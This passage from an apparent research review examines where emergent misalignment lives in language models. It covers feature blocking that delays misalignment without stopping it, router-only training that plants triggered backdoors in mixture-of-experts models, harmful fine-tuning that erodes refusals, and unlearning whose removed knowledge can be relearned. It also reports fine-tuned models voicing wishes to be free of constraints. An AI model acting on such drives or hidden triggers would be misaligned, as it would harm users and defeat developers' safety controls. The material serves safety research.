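where a is the activation vector at that token, ā is the average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to a. If g · d is −0.3 and the feature is 2 units above average, then δ is 0.6, which means that resetting the feature would raise the loss by about 0.6. A feature to which the loss is very sensitive still scores zero if it is no more active than usual. The team averaged δ over the tokens of the prompt and subtracted the score for the aligned answer from the score for the misaligned one.

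The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between a feature's current activation and its average, so the team checked the selected features by steering. Among the 100 features with the highest attribution, more could induce or suppress misalignment than among the 100 whose activations differed most from those in an aligned model.

The team repeated the exercise on a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, and the same feature ranked highest in both cases. The feature responds to heated political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive, extreme language. It raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature the team tried. A developer might prevent both unwanted behaviours by blocking this feature, but it seems to represent an over-the-top style rather than any one drive, so blocking it could also affect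 legitimate writing.

Features that weaken during fine-tuning matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice suppressed features related to explaining and giving advice. Restoring the most suppressed feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while incoherence stayed below 1%. But suppressing these features in the original model did much less to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that some features drive misalignment while others protect against it. A block that only stops harmful features from rising would not stop training from weakening the protective ones.

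### Blocking twenty features during training

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) restricted both kinds of change. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 20. Their method needs a misaligned model to learn from, so they first fine-tuned one on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice.

They then narrowed down the features in three steps:

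1. They compared the two models on 44 prompts and kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They steered with each of the 500. Steering the original model along a feature's change showed whether the feature could induce misalignment, and steering the misaligned model the other way showed whether it could repair it. About 80 features survived.
3. They varied the steering strength for each survivor, up to the point where more than 10% of answers became incoherent. From the features that could both induce and repair misalignment, they kept the 20 that repaired the most.

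Ustaomeroglu and Qu then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it again with an extra penalty:

L = L(fine-tuning) + λ · L(block)

L(block) = average over answer tokens of [ Σ max(0, z − z₀)² over K⁺ + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)² over K⁻ ]

Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. K⁺ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and K⁻ contains those that fall. A K⁺ feature that rises from 1.0 to 1.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, but one that drops from 1.0 to 0.6 adds nothing, because the penalty applies only to movement in the harmful direction. A KL penalty restrains all the model's predictions, whereas this one restrains only 20 features.

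With no penalty, 40% of answers to 29 held-out prompts were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ set to 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ set to 100,000, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. The incoherence seems to come from the layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not restrain. When the team froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

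The features found with financial advice also worked when the model was trained on other harmful data. Averaged over six training domains, a λ of 13,000 cut emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the rate of bad advice in the training domain, which the model was supposed to learn, fell by only 4% in relative terms. In the team's comparison, this was a better trade-off than they got from a KL penalty, inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The whole procedure also produced large reductions when repeated on a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

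Several controls show that the choice of features matters. Blocking 20 random features did nothing, and blocking the 20 that had changed most helped only partly. Swapping features at random between K⁺ and K⁻ weakened the effect, as did blocking only one of the two groups, which fits OpenAI's distinction between driving and protective features.

The number of blocked features also mattered. Misalignment dropped steeply when it rose from 10 to 13, but blocking only the three added features had little effect, so no single feature or group of three accounted for the drive on its own.

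### The misalignment returns

All these results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer with the penalty still on, misalignment gradually came back, even at high values of λ. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty's value stayed close to zero throughout, so training had not overridden the block.

They considered three explanations. The features might have drifted, so that the 20 blocked directions no longer represented what they had at the start. The layers after layer 20, where the penalty did not apply, might have learned to produce misalignment by themselves. Or the layers up to layer 20 might have learned to use other directions, outside the blocked set, for the same function.

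The argument against drift is the weakest. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the activations at layer 20 accurately, and earlier work had found that features are fairly stable under fine-tuning. But accurate reconstruction of the whole vector does not guarantee that each feature has kept its meaning.

The evidence on later layers is much better. The team froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training run. Misalignment still returned, so it does not require changes in those layers.

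The team also used activation patching on a model in which misalignment had returned. Each time the model generated a token, they replaced its activation vector at layer 20 with the original model's vector for the same text. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherence and only 2% refusals, even though all later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. Those layers don't produce misalignment when given the original model's activations at the generated tokens, so the harmful signal must already be present at layer 20.

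A separate patching test altered only the activations on the prompt, before the model answered. Patching layers before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or later layers, which suggests that the earlier layers set up the harmful answers. Neither test identifies the features responsible, because patching replaces the whole activation vector.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the new features by rerunning their selection procedure, this time comparing the relapsed model with the original. They scored each feature by adding the misalignment it could induce to the misalignment it could repair. The new features averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original 20 features, so layer 20 still contained directions that could steer the model towards harm, though less strongly. When the team blocked both sets, 100 features in all, misalignment stayed consistently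 lower during long training.

Together, the tests favour new routes at or before the blocked layer, but the evidence has two gaps. The larger set contained five times as many features, so part of its advantage may come from size alone. The penalty is also computed only on answers in the training data. A value near zero shows that the blocked features stayed low on financial questions, but they could have risen again on other questions without adding to the loss. Measuring the original 20 features on the test prompts would show whether they did.

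A small calculation shows why a block might delay misalignment without preventing it. Suppose that later layers measure a harmful tendency as

s = 0.8p + 0.6q

where p is a blocked feature and q lies outside the blocked set. Suppose also that a larger s lowers the training loss. Gradient descent raises p and q in proportion to their effects on s, so a step of size η raises s by η(0.8² + 0.6²) = η. With p held still, the same step raises s by 0.6²η = 0.36η. Training now needs about 2.8 times as many steps to reach the same level of harm. A test after one pass would make the block look very effective, and a test after three would find little difference.

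Blocking q as well would slow training further, but only until training began to use a third direction that also affects the later layers. Training would still favor such a direction because the general drive fits the training data better than the narrow habit does.

### Important without being irreplaceable

Patching and steering can show that a finished model depends on a component, but only training with that component blocked can show whether the model could have learned the same drive without it. The random controls show that the 20 features were causally important, but other components could also have carried the drive. A drive may be localised in every model that has it, but in different components in different models.

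Haseeb and Tahir's evidence about heads comes entirely from models that had already finished training. To test whether emergent misalignment needs the three common heads, someone would have to hold those heads' outputs at their original values throughout fine-tuning, and continue training well past the point where misalignment normally appears. Orgad and colleagues did train their models after deleting weights, and the pruned models stayed safer. But BLOCK-EM also looked safe after one pass through the training data, so repeating Orgad and colleagues' experiment with much longer training would be a harder test.

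Nadaf blocked a persona subspace in two ways, and only one prevented misalignment. Removing the subspace from a Qwen model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. In another experiment, Nadaf let the activations use the subspace but stopped the weights from updating along it. Misalignment was then 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Nadaf trained different sets of matrices in the two experiments, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the second result suggests that the drive can form without the weights writing directly into that subspace. They could have written along other directions, which later layers then converted into the persona.

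The successful block also stopped the model from giving bad advice in its training domain, so the experiment does not show that a developer can block the general drive and keep a narrow behaviour. Nadaf suggests that reckless advice on one subject may be part of what the subspace represents. BLOCK-EM kept the narrow behaviour, possibly because it left most of the activation space unconstrained, but this also left other routes open to misalignment. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, blocking more components generally reduced misalignment further, but blocking enough of them also tended to reduce learning of the training task.

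Other training data may call for a different block. Drake and Eberstadt describe an earlier method, concept ablation fine-tuning, that removes chosen directions from the activations during training and restores them afterwards. It cut the misalignment caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They argue that such methods work when the persona is a shortcut for learning a task otherwise largely unrelated to it, as with code. They suggest that steering away from the persona during training on bad medical advice backfired because that task may involve the persona in a more distributed way.

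A developer who controls the whole of a short fine-tuning run could still get real protection from a block like BLOCK-EM. But the penalty works only during training that includes it. Anyone who later fine-tunes the finished model on harmful data without the penalty can strengthen the original 20 features again and doesn't need to find a new route.

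## Do the experts of a mixture-of-experts model hold a harmful drive in?

To block a drive in an ordinary network, a developer first has to find the features or weights that carry it. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is already divided into parts. If its router sends code to some experts and conversation to others, fine-tuning on harmful code might change only the code experts, without affecting conversation. Several MoE models have shown very little emergent misalignment, but those experiments don't show that the experts are the reason. Other work shows that a change in the router can switch on a behaviour without changing any expert.

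### The compartment hypothesis

A token can only change the experts that process it. An MoE layer computes y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x) over the chosen experts, so the gradient of the loss L with respect to the weights θᵢ of expert i is

∂L/∂θᵢ = gᵢ(x) (∂Eᵢ/∂θᵢ)ᵀ (∂L/∂y)

When the router does not choose expert i, gᵢ(x) is zero and so is the gradient. The same factor matters again after fine-tuning. On a new token x′, the change in expert i shifts the layer's output by

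Δy = gᵢ(x′) ΔEᵢ(x′)

This is also zero unless the router chooses expert i for x′. If the router and the rest of the network stay unchanged, harm the experts learned can affect the model's output on new text only through experts that the router also chose for the training text.

Sparsity makes this overlap smaller for any two tokens. If a router picked k of N experts at random, two tokens would share a fraction k/N of their experts on average. That is 25% for Mixtral-8x7B (2 of 8 experts), 12.5% for gpt-oss-20b (4 of 32) and 6.25% for Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128).

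But fine-tuning uses many tokens. If routing were random, the chance that a given Qwen3 expert receives none of 100 tokens would be (1 − 8/128)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The roughly 100 tokens in a dozen lines of code would therefore update nearly every expert in the layer. Sparsity alone doesn't protect experts from being updated, so the hypothesis also requires the router to consistently send code and conversation to different experts.

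In a typical MoE model, nobody assigns subjects to experts. They specialise during training, as ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts*, and their specialities need not match the categories a safety researcher would choose. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compared how four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, route the same text in different languages. In the middle layers, the models relied on parameters that serve all languages, much like dense models, which have no experts and apply every weight to every token. The models also did better in languages whose routing resembled that of English.

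Two languages differ in almost every token, so if the middle layers use the same experts for both, they may also use the same experts for code and conversation when both involve a common idea, such as deceiving a user. This is a guess, since the study looked at languages, not drives. But an expert that handles deception in general would do little to keep a drive that produces insecure code from also producing bad advice.

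### MoE models with little emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, provided the first direct evidence for the hypothesis. The team fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice. Sparser models showed less emergent misalignment, and the team suggested that sparsity could be used to contain it.

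The team also fine-tuned only selected experts on misaligned data, which tests the hypothesis more directly than comparing whole models does. If a drive stays in the experts that learned it, misalignment on general questions should depend on how often those questions reach the selected experts. If misalignment is equally common whichever experts are trained, the separation between experts does not matter much.

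In January 2026, two participants in a research hackathon tested Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has a more unusual architecture. It uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token. Besides experts and attention, it has Mamba layers, which keep a compressed summary of the text so far and update it with each token, instead of looking back at every earlier token.

The pair fine-tuned the model on the 6,000 insecure-code examples, once with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and once by updating all the weights. They repeated both runs with secure code. They collected 1,200 answers to 24 questions from the original model and from each of 34 checkpoints saved during training. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 0.58%, or 7 in 1,200, about halfway through the LoRA run on insecure code. By the end of that run, the count had fallen to 1 in 1,200. They also reported that the workshop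 team had found less than 1% misaligned answers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, even after full fine-tuning.

The usual effect appeared only faintly. Of 10,800 answers from the fully fine-tuned insecure-code model, 9 contained a wish to be free from constraints. All nine were responses to one question about what the model would wish for, and eight were in JSON, a structured data format. No answers from the original model or the secure-code models contained this wish. Some other harmful answers, such as lists of scams in a code template about making money, were about as common after training on secure code, so the insecure code did not cause them.

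The pair's main explanation was the compartment hypothesis. They also suggested that Mamba layers might pass less from one domain to another than attention does, and that the model's safety training might be hard to undo. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because Nemotron has all three properties.

### Dense and MoE relatives side by side

Comparing dense and MoE models from the same family would control for some of these differences. Yan, Xu and He (2025) made such comparisons in *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, but they fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics rather than harmful data. They counted how many of 300 malicious requests each model complied with before and after fine-tuning. The training often weakened refusals, and they tested whether experts would limit the damage.

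Before fine-tuning, the MoE model in each of three pairs complied less often than its dense relative. The rates were 7% against 11% for Qwen3, 10% against 18% for Phi, and 35% against 76% for Mistral. In a later, larger set of experiments, the team fine-tuned four pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As a control, they trained the models on the stories from these problems with questions that only require copying a word. The table gives the change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points.

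| Family | Dense, mathematics | MoE, mathematics | Dense, copying | MoE, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | +0.3 | −0.4 | −4.8 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3 | +8.7 | −0.1 | −2.2 | −3.7 |
| Phi-3.5 | +5.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −5.3 |
| Mistral | +11.3 | +16.6 | +7.2 | +13.3 |

Three of the four MoE models barely changed after mathematics, which fits the hypothesis. Mixtral, the MoE model in the Mistral family, worsened more than any dense model. A supporter of the hypothesis could attribute this to Mixtral being the least sparse of the four, with compartments that are too few and too large. But the developer's safety training may explain the results at least as well as the number of experts, because Mixtral's refusals weakened almost as much after the copying exercise, and its dense relative had the largest rise of the dense models in both columns.

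The safety advantage of the MoE design also depends on which dense model it is compared with and whether step-by-step reasoning is on. The Qwen3 comparison pairs a 30-billion-parameter MoE model with a 4-billion-parameter dense model, which is a reasonable match by the number of parameters that act on each token (about 3 billion in the MoE model). Yan and colleagues also tested the dense Qwen3-32B, which is close to the MoE model in total size, but they did not fine-tune it. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B complied about as often as the MoE model on one set of malicious requests (7.6% against 7.4%) and less often on two others. With reasoning on, the MoE model was safer on all three.

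The same study listed the 100 MLP neurons most commonly active on mathematics problems and the 100 most commonly active on malicious requests. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 83% of layers had no neuron on both lists. In the dense Qwen3-4B, every layer had at least one.

Chance could explain why the lists share no neurons in 83% of the MoE model's layers, because an MoE layer has many more neurons to choose from than a dense one. Suppose that a dense layer has 10,000 neurons, an MoE layer has 100,000 across all its experts, and each list picks 100 at random from the layer. The lists would then have no neurons in common in 37% of dense layers and 90% of MoE layers. With layers of roughly these sizes, 83% would not be evidence that reasoning and safety are in separate parts of the MoE model. The dense result is more informative, because chance would not produce an overlap in every layer.

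In later experiments on dense models, Yan and colleagues switched off neurons associated with refusing. This raised the rate of harmful answers by 13 points and lowered mathematical accuracy by 18 points, compared with 7 points for random neurons. Dense models seem to use some of the same neurons for refusing and for mathematics. If switching off the refusal neurons of an MoE model left its mathematics intact, that would be much better evidence of compartments than a count of neurons. But it would not show that insecure code is separate from everyday advice, as the hypothesis requires.

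### Why a low rate is weak evidence of containment

Fine-tuning on insecure code causes little misalignment in many dense models, so the near-zero rates are less impressive than they look next to GPT-4o's 20%. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of the dense Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, only 0.3% of its answers were misaligned, which is lower than Nemotron's peak. OpenAI has also not disclosed whether GPT-4o is dense, so comparing it with Nemotron may not compare a dense model with an MoE model.

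Harmful advice in plain English is a better test, since it misaligned every dense model that Turner and colleagues tried, down to half a billion parameters. The workshop paper included medical advice, so its result is more valuable than a result on code alone. But it tested only three models, so a correlation means little. Even if sparsity were unrelated to misalignment, the three models would fall in the predicted order one time in six.

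The three models also differ in more than sparsity. They come from three developers, each with its own pretraining data and safety training, and Mixtral is the oldest. Before fine-tuning, Mixtral complied with 35% of malicious requests in Yan and colleagues' tests, compared with 7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A model that starts with weak safety training may become misaligned more easily, however many experts it has. Isolating the effect of experts would require giving a dense model and an MoE model the same pretraining data, the same safety training, and then the same harmful fine-tuning examples.

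The Nemotron experiment had only one training run per condition, so nobody knows how much the rate varies from run to run, and the apparent peak halfway through training rests on a difference of six answers. A language model judged the answers from 9 of the 35 checkpoints. For the other 26, the pair searched for keywords and read some answers themselves. A keyword search can find a stated wish to rule the world but could easily miss bad advice that sounds calm and plausible.

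A more basic gap is that the pair did not report how often the fine-tuned models wrote insecure code on new requests. A low rate of bad answers to general questions would show that something contained the drive only if Nemotron had learned to slip security flaws into code. If it hardly learned to do so, there was nothing to contain, and the low rate would not be evidence about the experts.

A researcher could tell these cases apart by forcing ordinary questions through the experts that changed most during fine-tuning. If the answers became misaligned but stayed coherent, the experts would contain the drive and the router would be preventing it from affecting ordinary conversation. Forcing equally unusual routing in the original model, which had no harmful training, would show whether the routing alone has the same effect.

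A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to standard questions can still have a drive that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found this conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, an MoE model, after training it on harmless conversation mixed with either insecure code or bad security advice, and also after training it on insecure code first and harmless conversation afterwards. DeepSeek-V3, on which V3.1 is based, uses about 38 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). That is under 6%, compared with 11% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a very sparse model can still learn a drive that goes beyond its training task.

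Conditional misalignment leaves room for a weaker version of the compartment hypothesis. A prompt that asks for an answer in a Python template might activate the code experts, and the drive with them, while an ordinary question would leave both inactive. The experts would then restrict when the drive appears but not what it makes the model do. However, Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment that depended on training cues in Qwen3-32B, a dense model, so a model doesn't need experts to restrict when a drive appears.

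A hidden drive of this kind is less likely in Nemotron. The 24 questions included versions that asked for JSON or a completed code template, and the rates stayed near zero on those too. Nemotron may be resistant to this dataset, but it is unclear whether its experts contribute to that resistance.

### Training the router alone

Fine-tuning can change the router as well as the experts, but the compartment hypothesis assumes that the router sorts inputs in a fixed way and that any drive would be in the experts.

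Suppose a layer has two experts. Expert A writes nothing along a harm direction, and expert B writes 5 units along it at full weight. On tokens with a certain trigger, the router gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The layer then writes 0.12 × 5 = 0.6 units along that direction. If a harmful reply starts 3 points behind a harmless one and gains a point for each unit, its probability is 8%.

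Now suppose that training changes only the router and swaps the two scores. The layer then writes 0.88 × 5 = 4.4 units, and the harmful reply has a probability of 80%, although neither expert has changed. If the router's new weights respond only to the trigger, all other tokens keep their old routing, and a test without the trigger does not detect the change.

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* reports an experiment on OLMoE, a small open MoE model with 16 layers of 64 experts each. The team froze every expert and fine-tuned only the routers on contaminated data, in which a trigger was paired with a target behaviour. The model learned to show the behaviour when the trigger was present, and its accuracy on clean inputs did not drop.

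To find the experts involved, the team then masked the expert in each layer that the trigger tokens used disproportionately. Across eight training runs with different random seeds, this cut the rate of the target behaviour on triggered inputs from about 0.998 to about 0.23. Masking matched control experts had little effect. The team traced most of the effect to one expert in layer 2 by masking one layer at a time and intervening on the outputs of single experts.

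This expert's weights were frozen, so it could not have learned the bad behaviour, though the masking result alone might suggest that it had. In the model without the contaminated training, the routers already tended to send the trigger tokens to the same expert, but this route did not control the output until the contaminated training changed the routers.

The behaviour is therefore localised in that masking a few experts mostly stops it, but the change that caused it is entirely in the routers. Restoring the original routers would undo that change completely, whereas deleting the experts would leave the routers altered and remove whatever else those experts do. To contain a drive in an expert, a developer has to control both the expert's weights and the routing to it.

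This was a planted trigger, not a broad drive, so the experiment does not show that router training can cause emergent misalignment. Someone could test that with the same method by freezing every weight outside the routers, including the experts, fine-tuning the routers on bad medical advice, and asking the usual general questions. Misaligned answers would mean that the frozen network already contained the drive, as the persona experiments suggest, and that routing alone could bring it out.

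### Harmful fine-tuning also shifts the routing

In ordinary fine-tuning, experts and routing change together. *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the routing changes and tested whether the change matters. It built on earlier findings that MoE models consistently send harmful requests to certain experts, and that refusals depend on those experts. People who control an open model's routing can exploit this dependence.

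The team measured routing drift as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned routing weights on a harmful request:

d = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), summed over the experts in a layer

where pᵢ is the weight that the original router gives expert i before the selection of the top few, and qᵢ is the weight after fine-tuning. They trained three MoE models on dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples, and separately on harmless instructions. In all six runs, drift and harmfulness rose together, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. Even harmless training shifted the routing of harmful requests and weakened refusals somewhat, though harmful training did more of both.

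These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare checkpoints along a single training run, and almost any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. The drift was also tiny, at most about 0.003. For comparison, if the weights of two experts move from 50% each to 52% and 48%, the drift is 0.0008. A small shift can still matter when an expert is close to the cutoff for selection, but it could equally be a by-product of larger changes elsewhere.

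The intervention by Kim and colleagues is better evidence. They added a penalty to the training loss for drift on 100 harmful requests, so that the model learned its new task while routing those requests much as before. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The first three models trained on summaries with 500 harmful examples mixed in, and the other five trained on 500 harmful examples alone.

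| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the routing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

OLMoE's score for the summaries fell only from 49.3 to 48.9. Adding safe examples to the training data, a defence designed for dense models, reduced OLMoE's harmfulness only from 62 to 46. The penalty also worked when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights, cutting harmfulness from 58 to 2, even though training could then change every expert.

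The router takes the residual stream as input, so a penalty on routing also restrains what earlier layers write there. To keep its routing unchanged in all 16 layers, OLMoE may have had to keep its whole internal representation of a harmful request close to the original. The penalty would then restrain the model's response to such requests in general, and routing would only be a convenient place to apply it. In that case, the penalty's effect would not show that routing carries the harm or that the experts matter little.

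Without protection, 500 harmful examples were enough to make gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparser two of the three models in the workshop paper, answer most harmful requests. This matters for the compartment hypothesis because it suggests that sparsity does not make a model's good behaviour hard to change. The result does not contradict the low rates of emergent misalignment, because the models were both trained and tested on harmful requests, so nothing had to spread from one domain to another.

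### Avoiding bad experts without repairing them

Restoring a fine-tuned model's original routing, with no further training, separates the effects of routing and weights more cleanly. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* for the opposite case, in which fine-tuning makes a model safer.

They fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights to refuse three sets of disguised harmful requests that had often got past its refusals. The model then refused almost every time. Next they forced the fine-tuned model to read each request with the same experts the original model had used, but let it choose its own experts while writing the answer. The table gives the share of harmless responses. The last two columns are for a model they trained with a different method, RASA, which repairs selected experts.

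| Requests | Original model | All weights trained | Same, original routing | Experts repaired | Same, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Set 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Set 3 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Restoring the old routing erased between half and three-quarters of the fully fine-tuned model's safety gain. Liang and colleagues conclude that much of the training had steered requests away from the experts responsible for harmful answers and left those experts largely uncorrected. In a Qwen3 model, full fine-tuning also raised the refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions from 5% to at least 50%, as one would expect if the router had started to favour experts that refuse.

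To repair experts directly, the team first had to find them. They paired each plain harmful request that the model refused with a disguised version that it answered, and scored each expert by

Δ = P(active | disguised request) − P(active | plain request)

An expert that is active for 30% of the disguised requests and 10% of the plain ones scores 0.2. The team then alternated between two steps. They froze the routers and trained only the high-scoring experts to refuse, then froze the experts and trained the routers to treat a disguised request like its plain version.

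The repaired model kept nearly all its safety when the team restored the old routing, partly because its experts had learned to refuse while the routers were frozen. In the fully trained model, the old routing sent tokens to experts that had since adapted to different ones. Some of its loss of safety may come from this mismatch rather than from experts that training had failed to correct. Forcing the old routing on harmless tasks and measuring the drop in performance would help test this.

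Liang and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the selected experts are responsible for the refusals. When they returned these experts to their original weights, the share of harmless responses fell from 1.00 to 0.31, while returning the same number of random experts left it at 0.92. This contrast was almost inevitable, because most of the random experts had never changed. In the second, more informative test, they copied only the repaired experts into the original model, keeping its original routers, and the share of harmless responses rose from 0.10 to 0.74. The experts alone supplied about 70% of the improvement.

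So a set of experts can carry a disposition, and researchers can even move it into another copy of the model. In this case the disposition was wanted, and it ended up in those experts because the team let training change only them in that step. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such restriction. Assigning harmful examples to chosen modules from the start is a different approach from hoping that a router trained for other purposes will send them there.

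The studies also disagree about where in OLMoE the important experts are. Between 86% and 96% of the experts that Liang and colleagues selected were in the first four layers, and the router-only experiment traced its trigger to layer 2. Kim and colleagues found the most drift in the upper layers, and a penalty on the upper half of the network protected the model about as well as one on every layer. Liang and colleagues note that their scores were, on average, similar across all layers. Most of the experts they selected were in the early layers because scores there varied most from one batch of requests to the next, so the location depends heavily on the measure used.

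Rerouting is the more worrying result for someone who wants to train away a harmful drive. The loss measures only what the model writes, so it falls just as far when the router avoids a harmful expert as when training corrects that expert. Zhu and colleagues saw this rerouting when they tried to make MoE models forget hazardous knowledge. A drive that survives in an unused expert could come back if later fine-tuning shifted the routing again, and Kim and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning shifts it.

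## Does erasing a behaviour after training show that it was contained?

If a developer trains an unwanted behaviour out of a finished model and everything else stays intact, that doesn't show that the behaviour had its own part of the network. Most unlearning methods change what a model writes but leave much of what it learned in the weights. The most thorough method so far works without locating the knowledge.

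### How a model learns to forget

Unlearning methods usually work from two datasets. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the first badly and the second well:

L = −L(forget) + L(retain)

Entropy maximisation, or MaxEnt, replaces the first term with the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities on the forget set and a uniform distribution, so the model becomes uninformative about the subject rather than wrong about it. If there were only four possible tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the divergence would be 0.45. It would reach zero when each token had 25%.

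RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on activations instead of outputs. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss as

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + β‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, x_f and x_r are forget and retain texts, u is a random direction of length one, and c sets how far along it the target lies. The first term pulls the activations for forget text towards a meaningless point, so later layers have nothing sensible to work with. The second holds all other activations in place. Some variants, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, change only the target, for example by adding a random vector to the original activation.

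None of these losses has a term for the weights that store the knowledge. Suppose the activation for a hazardous question is (2, 1) and the random target is (6, 8). Training can minimize RMU's first term by adding (4, 7) whenever the text looks hazardous. If later training weakens that addition, (2, 1) comes back, and the later layers can use it as they did before.

The losses also work better for removing knowledge than for removing drives. A developer may accept gibberish from a model asked about nerve agents, but a model with a drive to give bad financial advice should learn to give good advice, and training it towards noise or a uniform distribution doesn't teach that.

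Researchers often measure forgetting with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shows that unlearning can look nearly perfect on such tests while all the knowledge is still in the weights. The paper's method redirects a model's activations as the model runs and doesn't change its weights. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by less than a point.

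### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal more strictly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from what they would have been had the other year been correct. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

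I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimated it with an attack. They split the facts that the model should have lost into two sets, T and V, chosen so that knowing T gives no help in guessing V. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on T and tested it on V. If accuracy on V recovers, the facts in V must still have been in the weights. The score is

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same training)

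The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The forgotten dates could still be recovered even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%.

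Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on data unrelated to the forgotten subject could almost completely restore performance after unlearning with RMU and another method. A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for a harmless purpose could therefore bring back the hazardous knowledge by accident.

Deeb and Roger got a different result for invented people's birthdays, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU but under 35% after the other two methods. A rate under 35% is close to no recovery, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% on V after the same training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

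They tested only one such dataset, but the difference matters for drives. Emergent misalignment comes from a short fine-tuning run, so further training might really undo it. But the reckless characters that the fine-tuning brings out come from pretraining, and these methods failed to remove pretrained knowledge.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either, because training on T could fail to bring back V if the model suppressed each fact separately. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model that had to suppress some birthdays while still giving others. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack quickly restored it to 83%. The attack detected the suppression in this model, but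 it may not detect every kind.

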